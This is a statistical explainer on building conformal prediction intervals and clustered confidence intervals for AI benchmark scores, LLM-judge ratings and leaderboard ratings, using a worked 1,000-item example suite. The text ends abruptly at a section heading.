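# Conformal Error Bars for AI Evaluation Scores When Test Items Are Dependent or the Distribution Shifts

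## Benchmark scores, error bars and the conformal guarantee

A benchmark is a collection of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Developers and buyers use benchmark scores to compare AI systems. Each score is uncertain because it rests on a limited number of tasks, and an error bar is an interval around the score that shows how uncertain it is. Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to make an interval with a stated chance of containing a new outcome. It does not assume a normal distribution or a correct model, but it does require the past cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Benchmark items that share a topic or an author can violate that assumption, and so can month-to-month changes in who uses a deployed system. Statisticians have developed weighted and localized versions of conformal prediction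 for such data. Whether any of them gives a valid error bar for an evaluation score depends first on what the error bar is supposed to contain.

### What a score is, and what makes it move

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, arrange the results of an evaluation in a table with one row per system, one column per item and the graded result in each cell. An item is a single question or task. Their table for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, has 48 language models and 12,257 multiple-choice questions. Their table for SWE-bench, a set of software-engineering tasks, has 500 items and 134 rows, each a model together with the software that lets it act as an agent. A system's score is the mean of its row, which is the share of items it got right if every item is graded right or wrong.

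Run the same model on the same items again and the score will usually change a little, because language models choose their words partly at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise. Data noise, in the same terminology, comes from having these particular questions and not another equally good set. The law of total variance adds the two:

total variance = variance across items of the expected result + average over items of the variance between reruns

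If a model is right 75% of the time, a single result has variance 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, regardless of how much is data noise and how much is prediction noise. If the model always solves the same three quarters of the items and always fails the rest, the variance is all data noise, and rerunning does not reduce it. If it solves each item with probability 0.75, the variance is all prediction noise, and averaging over many reruns removes nearly all of it. Real models fall in between. Across many pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise was typically the larger part of the noise in the difference between two models on the same items. That finding does not carry over to the error bar on one model's score. Two similar models tend to fail the same hard questions, so much of the data noise cancels in the difference between their scores, but it does not cancel in a single model's score.

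Some evaluators turn off the randomness by making the model always pick the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Reruns then give the same results, but according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), this only hides the variation that ordinary sampling would reveal.

An error bar should include noise from the choice of test items only if the evaluator wants to generalize beyond those items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the two cases as separate targets. In the trade outlet Executive Gov's summary of the definitions, benchmark accuracy concerns a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy concerns a wider population of similar ones. Rerun noise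 is the only noise for the fixed set, but estimates for the population also depend on which items were chosen, and items often come in groups. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025), a study of multilingual language tasks, found that variation between tasks can account for most of the variance of an aggregate score, and that leaderboards that ignore it understate the total variance.

A benchmark score can also be wrong for deployment because users' requests may differ from the test items, and a provider may change the model without notice. In comments on a NIST draft, researchers at Princeton University refer to a growing body of field reports of a gap between AI agents' benchmark performance and their results in deployment. Adding more items of the same kind narrows the error bar but does not reduce that gap, so the score may still be the wrong number for deployment.

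### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval aims to contain a fixed unknown quantity, such as the mean score over the whole population of items, while a prediction interval aims to contain an outcome not yet observed, such as the result on a new item. Suppose n independent measurements each have standard deviation σ. If their average is used to estimate the population mean, the error has variance σ²/n, which goes to zero as n grows. If it is used to predict the next measurement, the error has variance σ²(1 + 1/n), which never falls below σ² because the new measurement has its own noise. The same "1 +" appears in the textbook prediction interval for linear regression, which *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) uses as its point of comparison. Conformal prediction directly supplies only prediction intervals,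 so a conformal interval printed as the error bar of a population mean is an interval for the wrong quantity.

The worked examples throughout use one invented test suite of 1,000 right-or-wrong items, with 20 items in each of 50 topics. The model under test gets 75% of the items right. Its results on any two items have a correlation of 0.1 if the items share a topic and are independent otherwise. All intervals have a target coverage of 90% unless stated otherwise.

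If all 1,000 results were independent, the standard error of the score would be √(0.1875/1,000), or 1.37 percentage points, and the usual 90% confidence interval would run from 72.7% to 77.3%. The results are not independent, so this interval is too narrow. Clustered standard errors, described later, widen it.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s. The version in widest use is split conformal prediction, which keeps the data for fitting a predictor apart from the data for measuring its errors. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, and Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give essentially this recipe:

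1. Fit a predictor f on one set of data, then leave it fixed.
2. Choose a function s(x, y) that measures how badly the prediction for a case with features x misses the outcome y. The simplest choice is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|. Its output is the nonconformity value (papers call it a nonconformity score).
3. Take n fresh cases with known outcomes, the calibration set, and compute their nonconformity values S₁, …, Sₙ.
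4. Sort these values and let q be the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. Here α is the tolerated miss rate, 0.1 for a 90% interval, and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
5. For a new case with features x, report every outcome y for which s(x, y) ≤ q. With the absolute error, this is the interval f(x) ± q.

Suppose an analyst forecasts the model's score on a topic from an older model's results. On nine randomly chosen topics, the forecasts miss by 2, 4, 6, 9, 11, 14, 17, 21 and 27 percentage points. For 90% coverage, k = ⌈0.9 × 10⌉ = 9, so q is the ninth smallest value, 27. If the forecast for a new topic is 72%, the interval runs from 45% to 99%. An 80% interval would use the eighth value and run from 51% to 93%. A 95% interval would need a tenth value, but there are only nine, so q is infinite and the interval runs from 0% to 100%. Nine cases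 is the smallest calibration set that gives a finite q for 90% coverage, since with eight cases k = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, which is more than the number of values available.

The n + 1 in step 4 matters a good deal when the calibration set is small. With ten calibration values, the ordinary 90th percentile is the ninth smallest, and an interval of that width would cover a new outcome only 9 times in 11, or 82%. The conformal rule uses the tenth smallest, which raises coverage to 10 in 11, or 91%.

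Using separate data for steps 1 and 3 also matters. A predictor usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so errors on the training cases would make q too small. Full conformal prediction avoids the split by refitting the predictor with the new case included, once for each possible outcome of that case. This uses the data better but takes far more computation.

The coverage guarantee holds for any function s. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of setting s to random noise: the resulting sets still have the promised coverage, but they are random collections of outcomes, large enough to include the true one often enough. A good choice of s makes the intervals narrow, or adapts their width to the difficulty of each case. For example, dividing the absolute error by an estimate of the noise at x makes the intervals wider for hard cases and narrower for easy ones.

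### Exchangeability and the proof

The guarantee depends on exchangeability. A list of random quantities is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but the condition is weaker than independence. Draws without replacement from a finite pool, for example, are exchangeable even though they depend on one another. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give an example with two results, each right or wrong. The results agree with probability 1/4 (1/8 for both right and 1/8 for both wrong) and differ with probability 3/4 (3/8 for each order). They are dependent, but swapping them does not change their joint distribution.

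The items in the invented suite are not exchangeable when listed topic by topic. Items 1 and 2 share a topic and have a correlation of 0.1, while items 1 and 21 are uncorrelated, so swapping items 2 and 21 changes the joint distribution. An evaluator can restore exchangeability by picking one of the 1,000 items at random as the new case and calibrating on the other 999, but the guarantee then applies only to an item from these 50 topics.

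The proof only requires counting ranks. Let Sₙ₊₁ be the nonconformity value of the new case at its true outcome. The interval contains that outcome exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. Because the predictor is fixed, each value depends only on its own case, so exchangeable cases give exchangeable values. Assume for now that no two values are equal. Then Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among the n + 1 values.

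Take first a rank of k or less, with k no larger than n. At most k − 1 calibration values lie below Sₙ₊₁, so q, the k-th smallest of them, lies above it and the interval covers. If the rank is greater than k, at least k calibration values lie below Sₙ₊₁, q among them, and the interval misses. Coverage therefore has probability exactly k/(n + 1). (When k is n + 1, q is infinite and the formula correctly gives 1.) Since k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up,

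1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains the new outcome) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The lower bound still holds when there are ties, because step 5 includes every outcome whose value equals q. The upper bound can fail unless the analyst breaks ties at random, as Angelopoulos and Bates note. For example, if a predictor forecasts 0.75 for every right-or-wrong item, each absolute error is either 0.25 or 0.75, and with so many ties the coverage can be far above 90%.

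The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the predictor. Tibshirani and colleagues use classical testing theory to show a converse, that any method with coverage of at least 1 − α for all exchangeable distributions must be a conformal method for some choice of s.

### Marginal, conditional and realized coverage

The probability in the proof, called marginal coverage, is an average over both the possible calibration sets and the possible new cases. An evaluator has one calibration set and often cares about one kind of case. Coverage may differ from 90% for that particular set or that kind of case.

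Realized coverage is the coverage that comes with the calibration set actually drawn. In the example with nine topics, q is the largest of nine errors, and if the nine errors happen to be small, the interval will be too narrow for every later topic. For independent cases without ties the size of this effect is easy to compute. Realized coverage is the probability that a new error falls below the largest of nine earlier ones, and the chance that this probability is less than c is c⁹. So there is a 13% chance that the "90%" interval really covers less than 80% of new topics. In general, realized coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, which gives these figures for 90% intervals:

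| Calibration cases | Rank k | Marginal coverage | Upper bound | Standard deviation of realized coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 90.0% | 100% | 9.0 points |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 92.0% | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 90.1% | 0.9 points |

The last row would be optimistic for the suite's own 1,000 items, since their results are not independent.

Conditional coverage is the coverage for a new case with given features, such as its topic. If half of all cases are easy, and the interval covers 99% of the easy cases but only 81% of the hard ones, marginal coverage is 90 percent. The guarantee then holds, but a user who brings only hard cases gets 81% coverage.

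Coverage of 90% at every value of the features would be better, but no useful method can promise it without assumptions on the distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues consider methods with coverage of at least 1 − α at every feature value and for every distribution of independent cases. They look at any feature value x₀ that has probability zero, as each exact value of a continuous feature does. The calibration set almost surely contains no case at x₀, so it would look the same if the outcome there were always 10% or always 95%. The method must therefore include each possible outcome at x₀ with probability at least 1 − α. For scores between 0% and 100% and α = 0.1, the interval at x₀ then has an average length of at least 90 points, which is no better than reporting the full range nine times in ten and the empty set otherwise. If outcomes can be any real number, the average length is infinite.

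There are two ways around the result. One is to make stronger assumptions. For example, the textbook regression interval has exact conditional coverage if the linear model with normal errors is true. The other is to condition on feature values that have positive probability, such as membership of one of 50 known topics, because the theorem does not apply to them. An evaluator can then calibrate separately within each topic, but this requires at least nine calibration cases per topic for a finite 90% interval and many more for a stable one.

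### The mass at infinity

The threshold q has another description, and the weighted methods all start from it. Place a mass of 1/(n + 1) on each calibration value S₁, …, Sₙ and the remaining 1/(n + 1) at infinity. Then q is the (1 − α)-quantile of this distribution, the smallest value at or below which at least 1 − α of the mass lies:

q = Quantile₁₋α ( mass 1/(n + 1) at each of S₁, …, Sₙ, and mass 1/(n + 1) at +∞ )

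The masses are equal because the cases are assumed to be exchangeable. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, argue that someone who sees all n + 1 cases without their order must regard each as equally likely to be the new one. The mass at infinity stands in for the new case's unknown nonconformity value. Replacing that value with infinity does not change whether the interval covers the new case. If the value is above the quantile, the replacement leaves the quantile where it is, and the interval still misses. If the value is at or below the quantile, the replacement cannot lower the quantile, so the interval still covers.

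With the nine topics, each mass is 0.1, and the running total reaches 0.9 at the ninth value, 27. With eight topics, each mass would be 1/9, and the eight finite values would total only 0.889, short of 0.9, so the quantile would be infinite.

When the cases are not exchangeable, equal masses are no longer right, and the remedies differ mainly in how they set new ones. Weighting for covariate shift gives more mass to the kinds of items that are more common in deployment. Methods for unknown drift give less to old results, and localized methods give more to calibration cases that resemble the new one. Suppose the topic with the 27-point miss resembles nothing in current use, and an analyst cuts its mass to 0.02, gives the other eight topics 0.115 each and leaves 0.06 at infinity. The running total now passes 0.9 at the eighth value, so q drops from 27 to 21 and the interval around a forecast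 of 72% narrows to 51%–93%. Whether it still covers 90% of the time depends on how well the new masses match the true chances. If the mass at infinity exceeds α, the interval is infinite, however many calibration cases there are.

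## What a conformal interval can cover in an evaluation

Before choosing weights, an evaluator has to decide which outcome the interval should contain. It could be the result on one new item, the mean of the next 200 items, a person's rating of one answer, or a new model's place on a leaderboard. Later sections discuss two other possibilities, accuracy on a new topic and an agent's quality score next month. Conformal prediction can handle each of these if the calibration set consists of outcomes of the same kind, but the intervals differ greatly in width.

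### One right-or-wrong item

Suppose an evaluator wants to predict the model's result on one new item of the invented suite and knows nothing about that item. The best available predictor gives the model a 75% chance of answering any item correctly. Its absolute errors on the calibration set are 0.25 for the 750 right answers and 0.75 for the 250 wrong ones. For 90% coverage, k is 901, and the 901st smallest error is 0.75. Both possible results have errors no larger than 0.75, so the prediction set is {right, wrong}, which always contains the new result but gives the evaluator no information about it.

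More calibration items would not help, because the uncertainty is about the new item, not the estimate of 75%. Information about the item would help. Suppose the predictor can separate the items into an easy half, which the model gets right 95% of the time, and a hard half, which it gets right 55% of the time. Average accuracy is still 75%. In a typical calibration set the 901st smallest value is now 0.55, so the set is {right} for an easy item and {right, wrong} for a hard one. Overall coverage is 97.5%, and half of the sets contain only one outcome.

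*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) fixes the prediction set at a single answer and looks for the highest coverage level that set can support. The method puts each question to the system several times, groups equivalent answers and ranks the groups by frequency. A question's nonconformity value is the rank of the correct answer. The "reliability level" is the number of calibration questions whose most frequent answer is correct, divided by n + 1, where n is the total number of calibration questions. GPT-4.1 gets 94.6% on a set of school mathematics problems, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano gets 66.5% on a broad multiple-choice test.

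If the most frequent answer were right on 750 of the suite's 1,000 items, the reliability level would be 750/1,001, or 74.9%. This is accuracy with a slightly larger denominator, and it has no error bar. Mouzouni puts the gap between the level and later performance at 1/(n + 1) or less. But the theorem behind that figure applies to a level chosen in advance, and the reliability level is computed from the calibration results. For a system that is right 75% of the time, the level computed from 50 questions (Mouzouni suggests 50 to 100) has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

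### The mean of the next m items

A buyer who plans to run 200 fresh items of the same kind cares about the mean of those 200 results. One way to bound that mean is to split the calibration set into batches of 200 and treat each batch mean as one case. A finite 90% bound needs at least nine batches, or 1,800 items, and the suite has enough items for only five.

Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2025), in *Batch Predictive Inference*, avoid this waste by using the calibration cases one at a time. Their method needs n calibration cases with known outcomes, the batch size m, a function that turns each case into a number, and a summary of the batch that never falls when one of those numbers rises. The mean, the median and other quantiles all meet this condition.

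The rank argument for a single new case extends to a batch of m new cases. With the n calibration values sorted, each new value gets the rank of the smallest calibration value that is at least as large, or n + 1 if there is none. The m ranks are then sorted. If the cases are exchangeable and have no ties, every non-decreasing list of m ranks between 1 and n + 1 is equally likely. The analyst drops the share α of lists with the most extreme ranks and reports the range of batch means that the remaining lists allow.

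Suppose three calibration items have grades of 4, 7 and 8 out of 10, and the batch consists of two new items. There are ten possible lists of ranks, from (1, 1) to (4, 4), each with probability 0.1. In the list (4, 4), both new grades are above 8. In the other nine, at least one new grade is 8 or less and the other is at most 10, so their mean is at most 9. The upper bound of 9 therefore holds with probability at least 90%.

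With three calibration items anyone can see which list to drop. In general the analyst needs a rule for ordering the lists, and to keep the guarantee the rule must not depend on the calibration values. For the mean, Lee and colleagues suggest ordering by the sum of the ranks. The cutoff is then a quantile of the rank sum over all equally likely lists. For n = 1,000 and m = 200 there are about 10²³³ lists, far too many to go through. A dynamic programme, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems, counts them instead. Let N(m, a, k) be the number of non-decreasing lists of m ranks that have no rank above a and add up to k. If the largest rank is r, the other m − 1 ranks are at most r and add up to k − r, so

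N(m, a, k) = N(m − 1, 1, k − 1) + N(m − 1, 2, k − 2) + … + N(m − 1, a, k − a)

In the small example, two lists add up to 6, (2, 4) and (3, 3), and the formula gives the same count. The analyst adds up the counts for every k to get the quantile, and uses a similar pass to find the largest and smallest batch means among the remaining lists. The running time grows polynomially in n and m. Lee and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for arbitrary summaries and orderings, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

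This ordering works poorly for right-or-wrong items, which make up many benchmarks. On the suite, it gives an interval from about 28% to 100% for the mean of the next 200 items, which is valid but too wide to be useful. With only two possible outcomes, the sum of the ranks only loosely constrains the number of right answers. The sorted calibration values are 250 zeros followed by 750 ones, so a batch of 200 right answers could have every rank at 251, giving a low sum.

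A better method for such items is the batch version of full conformal prediction, which tries every possible set of outcomes for the new batch. Lee and colleagues describe it but set it aside because it is too slow in general. For right-or-wrong items with no other features, only the number of right answers matters, so a batch of 200 has just 201 candidates. If the new batch had 161 right answers, the pooled 1,200 items would contain 911, and under exchangeability the batch would be a random 200 of those 1,200. The chance of 161 or more right answers in such a draw is just over 5%, so the method keeps 161. The same calculation for 162 gives a chance below 5%, so the method rejects it. At the lower end, the same test keeps 139 and rejects 138. The 90% interval therefore runs from 69.5% to 80.5%, and it requires only that the 1,200 results be exchangeable.

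A model judge's grades for the new batch can narrow the interval. In *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification*, Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2025) find all plausible combinations of labels for a batch and use them to bound the number of cases in each class. If the labels are right and wrong, dividing the bounds on the number of right answers by the batch size m gives bounds on the batch's score. A simple way to get joint coverage is to make a separate set for each case with a miss rate of α/m. Gazin and colleagues pool the evidence across cases and get sets that are never larger. For one handwritten five-digit postcode, at 95% coverage, the simple method leaves eight possible codes and theirs leaves six. One version of their method stays valid even if the share of right answers in the batch differs from that in the calibration set. It assumes that cases are independent and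 that the judge's grades for right answers have the same distribution as in the calibration set, and likewise for wrong answers.

### From a large batch to the population mean

For independent items, a normal approximation gives much the same interval as the exact calculation. The half-width for the mean of the next m items is

1.645 × √(0.1875 × (1/1,000 + 1/m))

The term 1/1,000 comes from the items already seen and the term 1/m from the new ones. Lee and colleagues also give a bound for independent outcomes in a known range, which needs no normal approximation and is easy to compute for huge batches. For results between 0 and 1 its half-width is √(½ × (1/n + 1/m) × ln(2/α)). On the suite the two compare as follows:

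| Target | Normal approximation | Bound without normality |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the next 50 items | ±10.3 points | ±17.7 points |
| Mean of the next 200 items | ±5.5 points | ±9.5 points |
| Mean of the next 1,000 items | ±3.2 points | ±5.5 points |
| Mean of the next 10,000 items | ±2.4 points | ±4.1 points |
| Population mean | ±2.3 points | ±3.9 points |

A confidence interval for the population mean is too narrow to forecast the score on a new sample. Suppose a supplier publishes a score of 75% with the usual confidence interval, 72.7% to 77.3%, and a buyer checks it with 200 fresh items. Even if nothing has changed, the buyer's score will fall outside that interval about half the time, and a buyer who treats the interval as a forecast will raise a false alarm each time. The ±5.5-point interval would almost always contain the population mean, but as a 90% confidence interval it is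 more than twice as wide as it needs to be.

Conformal prediction does not directly give an interval for a population mean, the last row of the table. Its guarantee comes from comparing a new outcome with past outcomes of the same kind, and an evaluator never observes a population mean, so there are no past errors in predicting one.

As m grows, the mean of m independent results approaches the population mean, so a prediction interval for the mean of a very large batch becomes a confidence interval for the population mean. The half-width stops falling at 2.3 points because only 1,000 items are available for the estimate. This indirect method gains very little, because the ordinary formula gives the same width in one line. It also requires more than exchangeability. If a coin toss decides whether all the items, old and new, come from an easy pool or a hard one, the results are exchangeable,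 but their long-run mean is the mean of the selected pool. The interval can therefore miss the average over both pools, however large the batch.

The figures in the table assume independent items. Correlation within topics widens both kinds of interval, and the interval for the batch also depends on whether the new items come from the old topics or from new ones.

### The rating a person would give

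Most conformal work on AI evaluation has instead targeted the rating a person would give a model's output. Many benchmarks ask for a summary or an explanation, which has no single right answer, and developers often use a language model as a judge to rate the output, say from 1 to 5. Human ratings are the standard but cost more. A conformal interval around the judge's rating can give a range that probably contains the human rating.

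Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine conformal methods for predicting the human rating of an output from the probabilities that a judge assigned to the ratings 1 to 5. For 1,600 news summaries, the target was the average rating from three people, separately for consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance. They also used 1,400 dialogue summaries and four sets of about 200 reasoning problems each. They randomly split each data set into calibration and test halves 30 times and aimed for 90% coverage.

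The recommended method mostly worked on the news summaries. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, its intervals for consistency were 0.69 points wide on average and covered 90.9% of the human ratings. Its intervals for coherence covered 89.6%, but they were 2.62 points wide on a scale that spans 4 points, so they can do little more than rule out one end of the scale.

Results on the reasoning sets were worse. On one set, a method covered an average of only 69% of the ratings over the 30 splits. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the small samples led to poor calibration, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because split conformal prediction keeps its average coverage at any sample size. With about 100 calibration cases and 100 test cases per split, the average over 30 random splits should be no more than about two points below 90%. A more likely cause is a departure from the standard procedure,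 such as fitting the predictor on the same cases that set the width of the interval. Sheng and colleagues' fix is to move the ends of each interval to the nearest possible ratings, which raised coverage in nearly every setting and in one case from 86.0% to 95.5%. This is sensible for ratings that can take only a few values, but it also hides the original shortfall in coverage.

They also suggest replacing the judge's rating with the midpoint of the interval. For fluency, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, this cut the mean squared error from 3.91 to 0.44. Part of that gain must come from the human ratings in the calibration set, which show the judge's average error and which the raw rating does not use.

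Several judges might do better than one unreliable judge. Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, takes a weighted average of the intervals from three judges and then widens or narrows it with a further calibration set. This last step is ordinary split conformal prediction, and Liu proves 90% coverage for independent, identically distributed cases. However, one version of the method covers only 74% and 71% on two of the reasoning sets, which does not fit the theorem. The results for the combined judges are also close to the plain average of the single-judge results. Those single-judge results match Sheng and colleagues' published figures to the last digit, although Liu's design calibrates each judge on 40% of the data and theirs on 50%. The study is therefore weak evidence that combining judges helps.

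Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, combine judges in another way, by training one model on their checklist answers. Each judge answers yes-or-no questions about a summary, and the model, which is made of decision trees, predicts a human rating from the answers. They trained it on four recent judge models, with five runs each, and put a conformal interval around the prediction. Average agreement between judges rose from 0.84 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. To test the intervals, they randomly flipped 20%, 40% or 60% of the checklist answers. The intervals widened as the share rose, as they should for unfamiliar inputs.

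Intervals are much wider for judges that assess images and text together. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, tested three such judges on 5,717 answers, each rated by one person, from 14 kinds of visual task. The judge LLaVA-Critic needed intervals 3.05 points wide on the 1-to-5 scale to reach 90% coverage. On a separate set of image captions, the same judge and method needed only 0.68 points. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to harder tasks and noisier human ratings, but their comparison cannot separate the two. The targets also differ, because the caption ratings were averages over several people, while the intervals for the 14 tasks had to cover a single person's rating, including that person's quirks.

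A judge's ratings can be informative even when its intervals are wide. Of the 14 tasks, questions about charts had the highest correlation between LLaVA-Critic's ratings and the human ones, 0.51, yet the intervals there were 3.08 points wide. The judge can often rank two answers correctly even though the right rating for each remains uncertain, so it may still be useful to a developer who only needs to choose between two systems. Combining all three judges gave intervals of 3.14 points, wider than the 2.85 points of the best single judge, which is further reason to doubt that adding judges by itself narrows the intervals.

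Kumar and colleagues state that they trained the predictor on the calibration set, but the proof requires separate training and calibration data. The overlap seems to have done little harm here, since coverage was 90.0% with about 2,860 calibration cases and only five inputs to the predictor. With 100 cases, it could do serious harm.

All four studies assume exchangeable outputs, and Liu's also assumes independence. As Mouzouni points out, a random split makes the cases in any fixed collection exchangeable, but the resulting guarantee applies only to other cases from that collection. The news summaries include several summaries of the same document. Nguyen and Ghose keep all judges' answers about one summary on the same side of the split, but two summaries of one document can still be on different sides. Good coverage in such a test shows that the intervals work for another summary of a document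 already in the calibration data. It is weaker evidence that they work for a new document, and weaker still if the test set is hand-picked or the judge is updated.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to one output at a time, so it does not ensure that 90% of the intervals in a particular batch will be right. Lee and colleagues' method can provide a batch-level guarantee by bounding a quantile of the batch's nonconformity values. With 800 calibration summaries and 200 new ones, individual intervals need roughly 93% coverage to give a 90% chance that at least 90% of the new intervals are right.

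### A new model's leaderboard rating

Among these studies, *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026), which concerns leaderboards, comes closest to an error bar for a model's overall result. On Chatbot Arena, people see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one of winning a vote. A new model needs many votes before its rating is reliable. The paper replaces the human voters with a model judge and uses conformal prediction to estimate a range for the rating that human votes would give.

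Here each calibration case is a whole model, so the exchangeability assumption applies to models rather than items. For every model that has both a judge-based and a human-based rating, Kargi and Salinas calculate the nonconformity value by dividing the gap between the two ratings by a standard error, which they get by resampling the model's comparisons. The interval for a new model is its judge-based rating plus or minus the conformal quantile times its own standard error. This interval is meant to cover the rating that people's votes produce on the human leaderboard, not the model's true ability or its accuracy on any set of items.

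They tested eight judges, each on about 25,000 comparisons among 55 models. In each of five random splits, they used 27 models for calibration and 28 for testing. When they counted each comparison only as a win, a tie or a loss, the judges ranked the models well but scored weak models too low and strong ones too high. The median 90% interval was between 132 and 261 points wide, depending on the judge.

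A judge may give two answers nearly equal scores or very different ones, and recording only a win or loss discards the size of the difference. Judges agreed with people on the winner only 53% of the time when the difference was close to zero, but 85% of the time when it was large. Kargi and Salinas therefore converted each difference into a probability of winning and fitted the models' ratings to these probabilities. The mean error fell from 45.9 to 17.9 points, and the median intervals shrank to between 74 and 143 points. With an interval of 78 points, typical of the better judges, the new model's win rate against a model rated at the interval's centre could still be anywhere from 44% to 56%.

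Coverage with the improved ratings was between 92% and 96%, close to the theoretical marginal coverage of 93%. With 27 calibration models, the quantile is the 26th smallest value, which gives marginal coverage of 26/28. With so few models, realized coverage also varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 5 points if the models are independent.

Random splits are an easier test than real use, where the new model arrives after the calibration models and is often stronger. Kargi and Salinas tested this with a later set of votes and three cutoff dates in May 2025, calibrating only on models that had appeared before each date. For the later models, coverage averaged 93.0% with the improved ratings but only 77.8% with plain wins and losses. We would expect this drop if newer models tend to be stronger, because the stretched scale rates strong models too high.

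The intervals were less reliable when the data changed. With the quantile from the original votes, nominal 90% intervals covered 71.2% of the models in the later set of votes and 82.4% in a French-language set. Recomputing the quantile on the new data brought coverage back to about 94% in both, but that requires collecting human ratings for a set of models on the new data, an expense that using the judge was supposed to avoid.

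## Dependence among benchmark items and the usual corrections

The usual 90% confidence interval for the invented suite, 2.3 points either side of the score, does not account for the correlation of 0.1 between items of the same topic. With 20 items per topic, even this small correlation cuts the interval's true coverage to about 67%. Evaluators correct for such dependence with methods from survey sampling and the social sciences, which widen the confidence interval for a mean. Dependence alone does not, however, break the guarantee of conformal prediction intervals.

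### Why results move together

A cluster is a set of items with a common source. Whatever helps or hurts a model on one item tends to affect its results on the others in the same way. A model that knows little pharmacology will miss many pharmacology questions, and one that misreads a passage will often get several questions about it wrong. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives templates as another cause. Many red-team prompts, which try to provoke harmful answers, are paraphrases of a smaller number of originals, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) treats all texts by one person as a cluster, because a classifier may do consistently well or badly on that person's writing.

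Faulty answer keys can have the same effect. If a benchmark's builder uses one faulty formula to compute the answers to every variant of a template, a model that solves the variants correctly will be marked wrong on all of them. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, looked for key errors in a set of 529 estimation problems on which 15 models tended to make the same mistakes. They flagged 5.5% of the items as possible key errors, but removing these items changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%, so most of the shared error had some other cause.

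Repeated answers to one item also form a cluster, so running 1,000 items ten times does not give an evaluator 10,000 independent results. In the same study, the errors of two answers by one model to the same problem had a correlation of 0.906. At that correlation, thirty answers to each problem give about as much information about the model's average error across problems as 1.1 independent answers per problem would.

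### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the correlation between the results of two items from the same cluster. It is also the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

On the suite, the variance of a single result is 0.1875, so the variance between topics is 0.1 × 0.1875 = 0.01875, which is a standard deviation of 13.7 percentage points. A correlation of 0.1 is thus compatible with large differences between topics, such as an underlying model accuracy of 61% in one topic and 89% in another.

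To see what this does to the score, take the number of right answers in one topic of m items. If each result has variance σ², the variance of the total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which goes back to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It is the ratio of the actual variance to the variance under independence. Topics are independent of one another, so the same factor applies to the whole score. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size, 1,000/2.9, or about 345. The standard error rises by a factor of √2.9, from 1.37 to 2.33 points, and the 90% interval widens from 2.3 to 3.8 points on either side of the score, so it now runs from 71.2% to 78.8%.

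Adding topics helps much more than adding items to existing topics. For the same total of 2,000 items, the half-width falls to 2.7 points with 100 topics of 20 items each, but only to 3.5 points with 50 topics of 40. With 50 topics, the effective sample size cannot exceed 50/0.1 = 500, however many items each topic has.

The formula assumes clusters of equal size. For unequal clusters, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* recommends using the average size for m, which works if the sizes are similar but can be very inaccurate otherwise. Suppose the suite had 10 topics of 60 items and 40 topics of 10. The average is still 20, but most items are now in large topics. The more exact formula replaces m with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of items, which is 40. The design effect is then 4.9 instead of 2.9, and the half-width is 5.0 points.

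Whether to apply the correction depends on which population of topics the evaluator has in mind. The 3.8-point interval is for the mean over a large population of topics, from which these 50 are a random sample. If only these 50 topics matter and all count equally, the differences between them are not sampling error, so only the variance within topics remains. The half-width is then 2.1 points, slightly less than if the items were treated as independent.

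### How much clustering benchmarks show

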